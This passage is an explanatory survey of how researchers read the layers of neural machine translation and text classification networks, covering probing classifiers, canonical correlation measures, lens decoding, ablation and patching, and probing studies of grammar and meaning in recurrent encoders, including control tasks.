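# What the layers of translation and text classification networks encode, and how far people can interpret them

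## How a sentence becomes layers of numbers, and how those layers are read

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate a sentence from one language into another. It has largely displaced statistical translation, which relied mainly on counts, according to Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*. Text classification assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a review. Engineers train both kinds of network end to end. They supply inputs with the desired outputs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the desired ones. Nobody specifies what the numbers computed between input and output should represent. Belinkov (2018), in *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, argued that this simplifies the engineering but often makes the network harder to interpret, because the role of each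 part becomes unclear. Researchers have since developed several ways to work out what those numbers represent.

### From words to vectors

A translation network might turn the English sentence "The soup was not good." into the German "Die Suppe war nicht gut." The network works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The English sentence has six. Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, and the index selects one column from a table called the embedding matrix. This column is the token's vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. At this point, "good" has the same vector in every sentence.

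The first layer, or processing stage, receives the six vectors and computes six new ones. The new vector at the position of "good" also depends on the surrounding words, so it can differ between "not good" and "very good". Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it, up to the top of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence. A word's representation at a given layer is the vector that the layer computes at the word's position, and a unit (or neuron) is one coordinate of that vector. In the base version of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, each layer has 768 units, as Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) note in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*.

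Layer numbering varies between papers. Belinkov calls the word vectors layer 0 and the first processing stage layer 1. Others call the first processing stage layer 0, so a network of 48 stages runs from layer 0 to layer 47. "Layer 6" can therefore mean the output of the sixth stage or the seventh, which matters a good deal in a network with only a few stages.

The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. In Stahlberg's notation, the probability of a translation y given a source sentence x is a product over the tokens of y, P(y | x) = ∏ P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x). Early systems encoded the source sentence as one fixed-length vector and translated long sentences poorly. Later systems use attention. At each step, the decoder computes a weight for every source position, with the weights adding up to one, and uses the weighted sum of the encoder's top-layer vectors to predict the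 next token. When it produces "nicht", for example, most of the weight might be on "not".

A text classifier also starts with word vectors and a stack of layers. After the last layer, it reduces the six vectors to one by averaging them, taking each unit's largest value across the sentence, or using the vector at one special position. It multiplies that vector by a small matrix with one row per label, which gives a score for each label, and then converts the scores into probabilities, such as 0.95 for "negative" and 0.05 for "positive".

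### Recurrent, convolutional and Transformer layers

A recurrent layer reads the sentence one token at a time. It computes the vector at position i from the input there and its own previous vector: hᵢ = f(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). The influence of "soup" reaches "good" in three steps, through "was" and "not". The most common choice for f is the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which also carries a second vector, the cell. At each word, the layer computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell persists, how much of the new word enters the cell and how much of the cell reaches the output. In plain recurrent networks, the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps, which makes links between distant words hard to learn. Gates reduce this problem. Many translation encoders run one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and join the two vectors at each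 position.

Convolutional layers compute each output vector from a short window of neighbouring vectors, using the same weights at every position. Each coordinate of the output, called a channel, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the window. With a window of three tokens, after one layer the vector at "good" depends on "not", "good" and the full stop. After two layers it depends on up to five tokens, and after three on up to seven, so deeper layers cover longer phrases.

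A Transformer layer connects all positions directly. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, using a separate linear transformation for each. The match between the query at "good" and the key at "not" determines how much of the value at "not" flows into the new vector at "good". For all positions at once, the operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, d is their length, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. A layer usually runs eight or more such operations, called heads, in parallel, then applies a small feed-forward network at each position separately. Both steps add their result to their input vector instead of replacing it. Attention alone does not take word order into account, so the network also adds a code for position to each word vector. Stahlberg warns against treating attention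 weights as word alignments, which map words to their translations, and adds that with several heads it is no longer obvious how to derive a single map.

### What each task allows a network to discard

"The film was not good." and "The soup was not good." should get the same sentiment label. A sentiment classifier can therefore discard the word "soup" between its lower and upper layers and still always give the right label. Training for the label does not penalise the network for keeping information about the word, but it does not reward it for doing so either.

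The translation encoder can discard much less information. If its top layer no longer distinguishes soup from film, the decoder has no reliable way to choose "Suppe". Stahlberg notes that a sentence vector for sentiment analysis can be small because it only has to convey the sentiment, while one for translation must carry enough to determine a whole target sentence. For the same reason, convolutional sentence models that lose the exact word order suit sentiment analysis better than translation. The translation encoder can still drop some details. It may merge "was not" and "wasn't", since both lead to the same German, and the decoder can learn the rules of German word order by itself. A property that fades in the upper layers of a translation encoder needs an explanation, whereas in a classifier it may simply have been irrelevant to the label.

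### Probes and top-activating text

A probe is a small classifier trained on the representations of a finished network. In Belinkov's description, a researcher trains the translation system, runs sentences through it and stores the vectors from one layer, then trains a separate classifier to predict a linguistic label from each vector while the translation system's weights stay fixed. To test whether layer 2 holds parts of speech, the researcher trains the probe on thousands of pairs, such as the layer-2 vector for "soup" with the label "noun" and the vector for "was" with "verb", and counts its correct predictions on new sentences. Belinkov links the method to mutual information, I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h), where H(z) is the uncertainty about the label z and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector h is known. The better the probe predicts, the more information about the label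 the vector must carry.

High accuracy shows that the probe can recover the property, but not that the translation system uses it, a causal question that Belinkov left to future work. Accuracy also depends on how powerful the probe is. When accuracy rises from one layer to the next, either the property has become easier for the probe to extract or more of the information about it is in the vector for the word in question. The six vectors of the higher layer together cannot hold more information about the sentence than the six below them, because each layer computes its output from the layer below.

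Researchers can also begin with a single unit and no list of labels. They run a large collection of text through the network and read the passages that give the unit its highest values. According to Sajjad and colleagues, Kádár and colleagues did this in 2017 by taking the twenty highest-scoring five-word contexts for each unit and naming their common theme by hand. If all twenty mention food, the unit plausibly responds to food. But the judgement is subjective, and some units play several roles in different contexts. Because the method examines units one at a time, it also misses any concept that a group of them represents jointly. Nor do the highest-scoring contexts show what the unit does in the thousands of sentences where its value is middling.

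### Comparing layers with canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how closely two sets of representations match, without using labels or concepts. The sets can come from two layers, two networks or two moments in training. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as the list of its values over a fixed set of inputs, and a layer as all the weighted sums of its units' lists. CCA finds the weighted sum of units in layer A and the weighted sum in layer B that correlate most strongly with each other. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no directions left. The similarity score is the average of the correlations.

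Suppose two layers have two units each, with these values on four sentences:

| Sentence | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

On its own, each unit of A correlates with B1 at only 0.71. Their sum, A1 + A2, equals B1 exactly, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The remaining difference, A1 − A2, has values 0, 2, −2 and 0, and its correlation with B2 is 0. The CCA score is the mean of the two correlations, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

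Dividing B2 by 20 leaves the score at 0.5, because CCA ignores scale. Raghu and colleagues considered many low-variance directions to be mostly noise. Their variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first keeps only the directions that together explain 99% of each layer's variance and then applies CCA. The shrunken B2 accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in B, so SVCCA drops it and the score rises to 1. The researchers also found that an image classifier using 25 well-chosen directions from a layer was nearly as accurate as one using all 512 of the layer's units.

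Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that a plain average of the correlations typically underestimates similarity because it counts every direction equally. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights each correlation by how much of the original layer its direction accounts for. The example scores 0.97 with weights from layer B but 0.5 with weights from layer A, whose two directions are equally strong. A PWCCA score therefore means little unless one knows which layer supplied the weights.

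The small number of values in the example also forces some of the similarity. Four values that average zero have only three degrees of freedom, so two pairs of independent units must share a direction, whatever they compute. With three independent units in each layer, the score would be 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that neither CCA nor any other measure that ignores invertible linear transformations can meaningfully compare layers with more dimensions than data points. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between examples in one layer with the pattern in the other. Even with ample data, these scores indicate how much two layers differ but do not identify the content that changed. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a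 survey of such measures, a high score does not establish that two networks behave alike, and networks with the same behaviour can have dissimilar representations.

### Decoding a layer with the network's own output stage

A language model ends with a matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to the vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranked list of words. This makes sense because each Transformer layer adds to a running vector, and so in effect updates a guess about the next word. The tuned lens refines this method by first applying a learned correction for each layer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) extended both lenses to recurrent language models.

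A translation system's decoder reads the encoder's vectors through attention, and the encoder has no vocabulary matrix at its end to turn them into words. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) therefore passes the vectors from encoder layer i directly to the full decoder, which generates a sentence from them. The paper tested this by asking Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder language model, for the capitals of 193 countries. With normally capitalised questions, decoding from some intermediate layers produced more correct answers than decoding from the top layer.

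A legible output is good evidence that the layer already contains the information the output stage needs. Gibberish is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the layer may hold it in a form the output stage cannot use. Fluency alone proves little about the layer, though. Langedijk and colleagues found that the decoder of a small model trained on logic formulas produced properly formatted answers even from random noise.

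### Ablation, activation patching and BLEU

To find out whether a network depends on one of its parts, researchers have to change that part. In ablation, they set a unit or group of units to zero, or to another fixed value, and measure how much worse the network performs. A large drop in performance shows dependence, but if a unit is never zero in normal use, setting it to zero may itself cause part of the drop. A small drop is ambiguous because other units may carry the same information. Testing every combination of units would resolve the ambiguity, but Sajjad and colleagues point out that this search is intractable, and the published shortcuts are approximations.

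Activation patching replaces a vector with one from another run. For example, a researcher can run a sentiment classifier on "The soup was very good." and store the layer-3 vector at "good", then insert it at the same position when the classifier runs on "The soup was not good." If the label changes to "positive", the original vector at "good" already carried the effect of the negation by layer 3. If the label does not change, the negation may still have been encoded at "not" or across several positions. The result applies only to that sentence pair and position, and it does not show how the earlier layers produced the vector.

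Researchers usually measure the damage to a translation system as a drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a translation with a human reference. BLEU calculates the share of the translation's single words, word pairs, triples and sequences of four that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference. For example, if the translation is "the soup was not good" and the reference is "the soup was not very good", the shares are 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and their geometric mean is 0.71. The penalty for having five words instead of six is e^(1 − 6/5) = 0.82, so the score is 58. "The soup was bad" would score 0 because it shares no sequence of four words with the reference. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such cases, but BLEU still rewards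 shared wording and reflects meaning only indirectly.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. He separated transparency, an understanding of how a model works, from explanations after the fact. Transparency has degrees. A model is simulatable if a person could step through its whole calculation in reasonable time, which rules out any translation network. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, the standard Belinkov aims for.

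Work on layers uses "interpretable" in three senses. In the weakest, a probe or a lens can extract a named property from the layer. In a stricter sense, a single unit or feature must match a concept that a person recognises. A feature here is one of the directions that a method called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a layer. In the most demanding sense, someone understands what the layer contributes to the output, and only interventions such as ablation and patching provide direct evidence of that.

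Information can be recoverable from a layer, a unit can respond to a recognizable concept, and a unit can affect the network's output, each without the others being true. For example, a probe may recover parts of speech almost perfectly from a layer in which no single unit tracks nouns. Removing a unit that responds only to food words may change none of a sentiment classifier's labels. In a translation network, setting a unit to zero may ruin the translation even though the sentences that activate it most have no visible theme.

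## Grammar and meaning in the layers of recurrent translation encoders

Some older translation systems received a grammatical analysis of each source sentence along with its words, but a recurrent encoder receives only the words. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, found that the encoder still learns some grammar as a by-product of learning to translate, with different kinds of grammar at different depths. Between 2017 and 2020, other studies extended the work to more languages, deeper encoders and word meaning. The results only weakly support the idea that lower layers encode grammar and higher layers encode meaning.

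Shi and colleagues began with voice, the difference between "The cook made the soup" and "The soup was made by the cook". They trained an English–French translation system and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, here English. Each encoder turned each of 10,000 labelled sentences into a vector of 1,000 numbers. They trained a linear probe on 9,000 of these vectors to tell active sentences from passive ones. On the remaining 1,000 sentences, it was right 92.7% of the time with the translation encoder's vectors and 82.6% with the autoencoder's.

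They then probed two-layer encoders for properties of whole sentences, such as voice and tense, and of single words, such as part of speech. Word properties were easier to predict from the lower layer, and sentence properties from the upper layer. The results were similar whether the system translated into French or German. Part-of-speech information was also spread over more units in the translation encoders than in a network trained to produce parse trees, which are branching diagrams that show how words group into phrases.

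### Word structure in two-layer encoders

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained a translation model, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector, a form of probing that has since become common. The classifier doesn't receive the neighbouring words, so any information it uses about the context must already be in the vector.

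They studied morphology, the internal structure of words. A full morphological tag for the German word "empfängt" ("receives"), for example, records that it is a finite verb in the third person singular, present tense and indicative mood. The translation systems were LSTMs with two layers of 500 units, trained on TED talk transcripts. They translated Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and Arabic into Hebrew and German.

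Tags were usually most accurate when predicted from the first layer. For French parts of speech, accuracy was 92.1% from the word vectors, 95.1% from layer 1 and 94.6% from layer 2. For full German morphological tags, the figures were 87.6%, 89.5% and 88.7%. Yet systems with two layers translated better than systems with one. In Arabic–Hebrew translation, the second layer added 1.11 BLEU with words as input and 0.56 with characters. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that the lower layer concentrates on the structure of words and the higher layer on their meaning. The evidence for the claim about structure was differences of about one point or less. Accuracy on German parts of speech fell by only 0.1 points between the layers, and for Czech with character input it rose from 79.1% at layer 1 to 80.6% at layer 2. The claim about meaning was a guess, because the study did not test meaning.

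The form of the input mattered far more than the layer. A word-based system looks up one vector for each word in its vocabulary. A character-based system computes the vector from the word's spelling, here with a small convolutional network. On hand-annotated Arabic text, part-of-speech accuracy rose from 80.3% with words to 93.7% with characters, and BLEU for Arabic–English translation rose from 24.7 to 28.4. Arabic writes "the" as a prefix, "Al-", and marks most regular plurals with a few suffixes, so the spelling of an unfamiliar word indicates much of its grammar. In the Arabic–Hebrew system, characters improved part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words absent from the training data. The gain was smaller for more frequent words, since a word-based system can learn how a common word is used from its many occurrences.

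Attention also had a large effect. When Belinkov and colleagues trained an Arabic–English system without it, accuracy on the encoder's vectors fell from 89.6% to 74.1%, and BLEU fell from 24.7 to 11.9. This is probably because a decoder without attention receives only a summary of the sentence, so training no longer pushes the encoder to keep a word's properties at that word's position.

### Semantic tags in four-layer encoders

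The missing test of meaning came later the same year. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, compared part-of-speech tags with semantic tags, which classify words by what they contribute to the meaning of a sentence. Two of their example sentences differ only in the position of one word:

- Sarah bought herself a book.
- Sarah herself bought a book.

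"Herself" has the same part of speech, personal pronoun, in both sentences. It is reflexive in the first, where it identifies who the book is for, and adds emphasis in the second. A Spanish translation needs the pronoun "se" for the first and the intensifier "misma" for the second, so encoding "herself" as a different vector in each sentence would help the network translate it.

The tag set has 66 such classes. "This" and "that" share a part of speech but receive different semantic tags, as do "every", "no" and "some". Proper nouns have separate tags for people, places, organisations and so on. A comma can also receive different tags, depending on whether it separates items in a list or introduces a phrase that renames the noun before it.

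The encoders had four LSTM layers of 500 units and read from left to right. The training data were the first 2 million sentences of a United Nations corpus that exists in six languages. Each system therefore read the same English sentences, and only the language it translated them into changed. For the part-of-speech probe, the researchers used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated English text. The probes had one hidden layer. They reached these accuracies, in per cent, on English words:

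| Source of prediction | Part of speech: into Arabic | Into Spanish | Into Chinese | Semantic tag: into Arabic | Into Spanish | Into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (word vectors) | 88.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| Layer 1 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Layer 2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.3 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.2 |
| Layer 3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
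| Layer 4 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| Most frequent tag | 91.95 | 91.95 | 91.95 | 82.00 | 82.00 | 82.00 |
| Direct tagger | 95.55 | 95.55 | 95.55 | 91.41 | 91.41 | 91.41 |

The last two rows do not involve a translation system, so their values are the same for every language. The most-frequent-tag baseline gives each word its most common tag in the training data, regardless of the sentence. The direct tagger is an encoder-decoder trained to turn words into tags, and the researchers treated its score as an upper bound.

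For parts of speech, no layer of the translation encoder beats the lookup table's 91.95% by more than about half a point. Belinkov and colleagues noted that earlier studies, including their own, had reported larger margins because they compared the probe with a weaker baseline, which gave every word the single most common tag. Semantic tags are better evidence that the encoder uses context, because the fourth layer beats the lookup table's 82% by about six points.

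### Testing "grammar low, meaning high"

Most of the improvement in semantic tagging comes at layer 1, which scores about six points higher than the word vectors. The three layers above it add 0.4 points for Arabic, 0.9 for Spanish and nothing for Chinese. Layers 2 and 3 are often slightly worse than layer 1. So most of the recoverable meaning, as these tags define it, is already present in the first layer with access to context.

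Lower layers do not always encode grammar best. Part-of-speech accuracy peaks at layer 1 when the target language is Arabic, Russian or Chinese, but at layer 4 when it is Spanish or French, reaching 92.4% and 92.5% respectively. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that English parts of speech may stay useful up to the top layer for French and Spanish because these languages resemble English more closely than the others do. This is hard to check with only five target languages.

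The results still partly support the slogan. In all five languages, moving from layer 1 to layer 4 helps semantic tagging more than part-of-speech tagging, by between 0.2 points (French) and 1.0 (Chinese). The semantic gain is statistically significant for every language except Chinese, but the test set contains about 265,000 words, so even a small gain can be significant. For Arabic, the gain amounts to roughly 1,100 more words tagged correctly.

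When the researchers replaced the left-to-right encoder with one that reads in both directions, semantic accuracy rose by three to four points at every layer above the word vectors. Averaged over the target languages, it reached 91.9% at layer 4, slightly above the supposed upper bound. A word's vector could now reflect the words after it, which helped far more than adding three layers had. Shallower encoders did no worse. The top layer averaged 88.7% on semantic tags in a two-layer encoder and 88.2% in a four-layer one. At each depth the researchers tried, the top layer was the best for semantic tags, but only by a few tenths of a point. This fits the idea that a layer's closeness to the decoder matters, rather than the number of layers below it.

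The average also combines tags with different results. Layer 4 improved most on words that mark how parts of a sentence relate to each other. In "they would not sign and insisted on changes", "and" joins two clauses, whereas in "murder and sabotage" it joins two nouns. The layer-4 probe tagged the first "and" correctly, while the layer-1 probe confused it with the second kind. Layer 4 was also better on verb tense, quantifiers and comparatives. It was worse on words for negation, possibility and necessity, such as "not", "may" and "must". These words are few and mostly unambiguous, so a probe can memorise them. Although the tags for names of people, places and organisations seem clearly semantic, layer 4 did not improve significantly on them.

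Some of the test labels were also wrong. The researchers examined the first three cases where the layer-1 probe matched the official tag for "and" but the layer-4 probe did not. In two, the official tag was wrong and the layer-4 probe was right. They also found one probable error that favoured layer 4. These few examples don't show how common such errors are, but with gains of half a point, even a small number matters. Researchers later devised control tasks to check whether differences between layers come from the representations or the probe.

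### Copying compared with translating

Along with the five translation systems, Belinkov and colleagues trained an English autoencoder on the same sentences. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6, while the translation systems scored between 32.1 and 49.1. Yet the autoencoder's vectors were worse than theirs for predicting both kinds of tag, and the predictions became less accurate in deeper layers. Semantic tagging accuracy fell from 84.5% at layer 1 to 82.1% at layer 4, no better than the lookup table. Part-of-speech accuracy fell from 89.4% to 86.9%, below that of the autoencoder's own word vectors.

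The two sentences about Sarah show why. To copy "herself", the decoder needs only the word's identity and position. Whether the word is reflexive or emphatic does not affect the output, so copying does not train the encoder to distinguish the two uses, whereas a translator into Spanish has to distinguish them.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, found the same pattern in Arabic. A word-based Arabic autoencoder reached 80.4 BLEU, and a probe recovered parts of speech from its vectors with 67.2% accuracy. The Arabic–English translator scored only 23.8 BLEU, but the probe reached 80.2% accuracy on its vectors. A high BLEU score therefore does not guarantee linguistically informative vectors. The comparison also rules out the simple explanation that translation encoders encode grammar because any network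 able to carry a sentence from input to output must do so. It does not show that translation is special, because the autoencoder only has to copy its input, which is an unusually easy task.

### Why the target language mattered less with more data

In the TED-talk experiments, translators from Arabic into English learned more about Arabic word structure than translators into Hebrew did, even though Hebrew has a similar and equally rich system of word forms. Part-of-speech accuracy was 80.2% when the target was English, 78.9% for German and 78.1% for Hebrew. BLEU fell in the same order, from 23.8 to 11.5 to 9.5. A plausible explanation is that the harder target languages produced weaker translators, which had learned less about the source.

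If so, more training data should shrink the effect, because each system gets closer to the limit of what it can learn. In the United Nations experiments, which used roughly ten times as much data, the layer-4 scores for Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian lay within about half a point of each other on both tasks. To check that data size was responsible, Belinkov and colleagues retrained the systems on 200,000 sentences. Part-of-speech accuracy for the same four languages then ranged from 88.6% to 90.0%, and semantic accuracy from 85.2% to 86.1%.

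Data size explains most of the variation among the other four languages, but it explains the Chinese results less well. The part-of-speech score for Chinese at layer 4 was 2.6 points below that of the best language with the small corpus, and the gap only narrowed to 2.0 points with the large corpus. The 2019 article also mentions a 2018 experiment by Bisazza and Tump that examined individual grammatical features and reached contrasting results, so the influence of the target language remained unsettled.

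Training an encoder with several target languages at once may help it capture semantic relations. In the 2019 article, an English encoder trained with four target languages scored 81.2% on a test of these relations, compared with 78.8% for one trained only with Czech. Doubling the size of the vectors in the Czech-only system raised its score only to 79.3%. But the multilingual system also trained on about four times as many sentence pairs, so the variety of languages may not explain all of the improvement.

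### Relations between words

A tag describes one word, but grammar and meaning also consist of relations between words. Belinkov and colleagues tested for these relations in 2019, using encoders of up to four layers. The probe took the vectors of two related words, joined end to end, and predicted the relation between them. In "He works without his glasses", for example, a semantic relation called accompaniment links "works" and "glasses". The English data had 87 types of semantic relation. A separate test covered syntactic relations, such as subject and object. The probe was linear this time, which limited how much of the task the probe itself could learn.

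The probe classified 81.5% of the English semantic relations correctly when given the joined vectors from all layers, compared with 57.3% for a baseline that chose the most frequent label for each pair of words. Single layers scored lower than the combination, and the best ones were near the top. For semantic relations, layer 4 was best in the Czech–English and English–German systems, and layer 3 was best in the English–Czech system. For syntactic relations, layer 4 was best in all but the French encoder, where layer 3 was best. The same held, with one exception, for supertags, which are detailed labels that describe how a word combines with the phrases around it. In the English–German system, supertag accuracy rose from 88.2% at layer 1 to 89.5% at layer 4 and reached 91.6% with all layers combined. The gain from combining layers may come partly from the extra information in the lower layers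 and partly from the larger number of inputs to the probe.

The distance between related words explains much of the benefit from depth. As two words moved farther apart, accuracy on the syntactic relation between them dropped by up to 25 points in the lower layers, but by less than five in the higher layers. Accuracy improved most with depth on relations that usually span many words, such as the link between a main clause and an adverbial clause. For some of these, layer 4 was 20 to 25 points better than layer 1. Accuracy on links between a noun and its article hardly changed.

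The upper layers also tended to help more with semantic relations between distant words. Accompaniment, one of the five relations that gained most, had an average distance of 6.9 words, compared with 3.3 for semantic relations overall. Predictions of the relation between "almost" and a following quantity, which were 1.9 words apart on average, got worse in some upper layers. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the upper layers hardly helped with words such as "However", which are on average 7.7 words from the verb they attach to. There are few such words, and a probe can memorise their label from the word alone.

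The form of the input also made a difference, and its effect depended on the task. On full morphological tags, the Czech–English encoder scored 88.3% with characters as input and 78.6% with subwords, which are frequent fragments of words. On semantic relations, the character-based encoder did worse, with 84.3% against 86.3% for the best subword system. An LSTM that reads characters has many more steps between distant words. A third layer raised the character-based encoder's score to 85.2%, which suggests that depth partly makes up for the longer path.

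These findings fit a division between local and long-range information better than one between grammar and meaning. Belinkov and colleagues noticed no clear separation between syntactic and semantic properties across the layers. They also stressed that their evidence, like that of other probing studies, was correlational.

### Phrases of increasing size

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) give the clearest evidence that grammar does not simply belong to the lower layers, in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*. They probed for the phrases that contain a word, from the smallest outwards. In "Sarah bought herself a book", "book" is a noun. Its parent is the noun phrase "a book", its grandparent is the verb phrase "bought herself a book", and its great-grandparent is the whole sentence. The probe had to predict the type of each from the vector at "book".

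The translation encoder had four bidirectional LSTM layers and came from an English–German system with a BLEU score of 21.4. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Label | Most frequent label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| Parent phrase | 81.9 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 53.7 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
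| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 67.5 |

From layer 1 to layer 4, part-of-speech accuracy falls by 0.8 points, while the score rises by 1.1 for parents, 7.0 for grandparents and 11.2 for great-grandparents. All four are properties of grammar, and the last two improve far more with depth than the semantic tags did. They were still improving at the top layer. Blevins and colleagues proposed that each layer may build larger phrases out of the smaller ones that the layer below has identified.

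Some networks trained for other tasks lost part of this information in their upper layers. In a model that Blevins and colleagues examined, which labels semantic roles such as who did what to whom, accuracy on great-grandparents rose to 64.5% at layer 3 and dropped to 54.9% at layer 4. In a language model, accuracy on all three phrase labels peaked at layer 2. The researchers suggested that information specific to the task, such as the probabilities of the next word, replaces grammar in the upper layers of these networks. A translation encoder does not produce such output itself, because its top layer feeds a decoder that generates the whole sentence. The models also differed in architecture and training data, so the task may not be the only cause.

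Blevins and colleagues found a less simple pattern in a second experiment, in which the probe had to decide whether two words were directly linked by grammar. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the translation encoder, accuracy rose from 61% at the word vectors to 73% at layer 1, then fell to 63% and stayed there through layer 4. The language model and the semantic-role model both peaked at layer 3. Blevins and colleagues do not explain why the translation encoder peaked early.

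A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2019 result that syntactic relations are easiest to recover near the top. In 2019 the probe was given two related words and only had to classify their relation. The words' own roles may often be enough for that, since a noun that serves as a subject is probably the subject of the verb it is paired with. To detect a link, the probe has to compare the two vectors and determine whether these particular words are related. The upper layers of a translation encoder may represent a word's role well and still make it hard to identify which word it is related to.

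Recurrent encoders may also miss some grammar altogether. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compared a parser based on an explicit probabilistic grammar with translation encoders and with recurrent networks trained directly on syntax. The parser was less accurate overall, but it often did well on the sentences where the recurrent networks did badly. The paper interprets this as a sign that the recurrent architecture limits the types of syntax a network can learn.

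## Whether probe accuracy can rank layers

Tagging accuracy often differed by a point or less between the layers of recurrent translation encoders, yet later work treated these differences as a ranking. *Bird's Eye* (2021), for example, summarised the 2017 semantic-tagging study as showing that lower layers are better at parts of speech and higher layers encode meaning. There are two reasons to doubt such rankings. A probe may learn the task from its own training data and take little from the layer except the word's identity. Even if the layer contains the property, the network may never use it.

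### Control tasks

A probe that labels "soup" as a noun may have found the part of speech in the vector, or it may have identified the word and used a label memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe could be by memorising alone. They gave each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "soup" was assigned "adverb", every "soup" in the corpus counted as an adverb, whatever the sentence. They then trained the same type of probe on these labels. No rule of grammar predicts them, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

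The vectors came from ELMo, a pretrained language model with two LSTM layers above its word vectors. On layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer raised accuracy on real tags by just 0.1 points but let the probe memorize many more of the random tags. Cutting it to 10 units lowered the random-tag score to 80.6% and the real-tag score only to 97.2%. The probes in the 2017 semantic-tagging study also had a hidden layer, so the same caution applies to their scores.

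Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's layers with each other and with an untrained LSTM that read the same word vectors. These are the part-of-speech results:

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

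The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better. They suggested that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut.

The selectivity figures do not show that layer 2 is better. Its lead comes entirely from the random tags, on which it scores 6 points lower. A layer could also become more selective by losing some information about word identity, without gaining any about grammar. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The ELMo results support only the weaker conclusion that the probe relied less on memorised words.

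The reversal also depends on the task. When the probe had to find the word that each word attaches to grammatically, the simplest probe scored higher on layer 1 than on layer 2 in both accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). Layer 2 was more selective only when the probe had a hidden layer.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity contradicted the paper's other tests. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared. The paper questioned the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. If the word alone determines the label, any vector that identifies the word contains enough information to predict the label.

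A control task therefore has to test for the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave every position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control.

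### Untrained encoders

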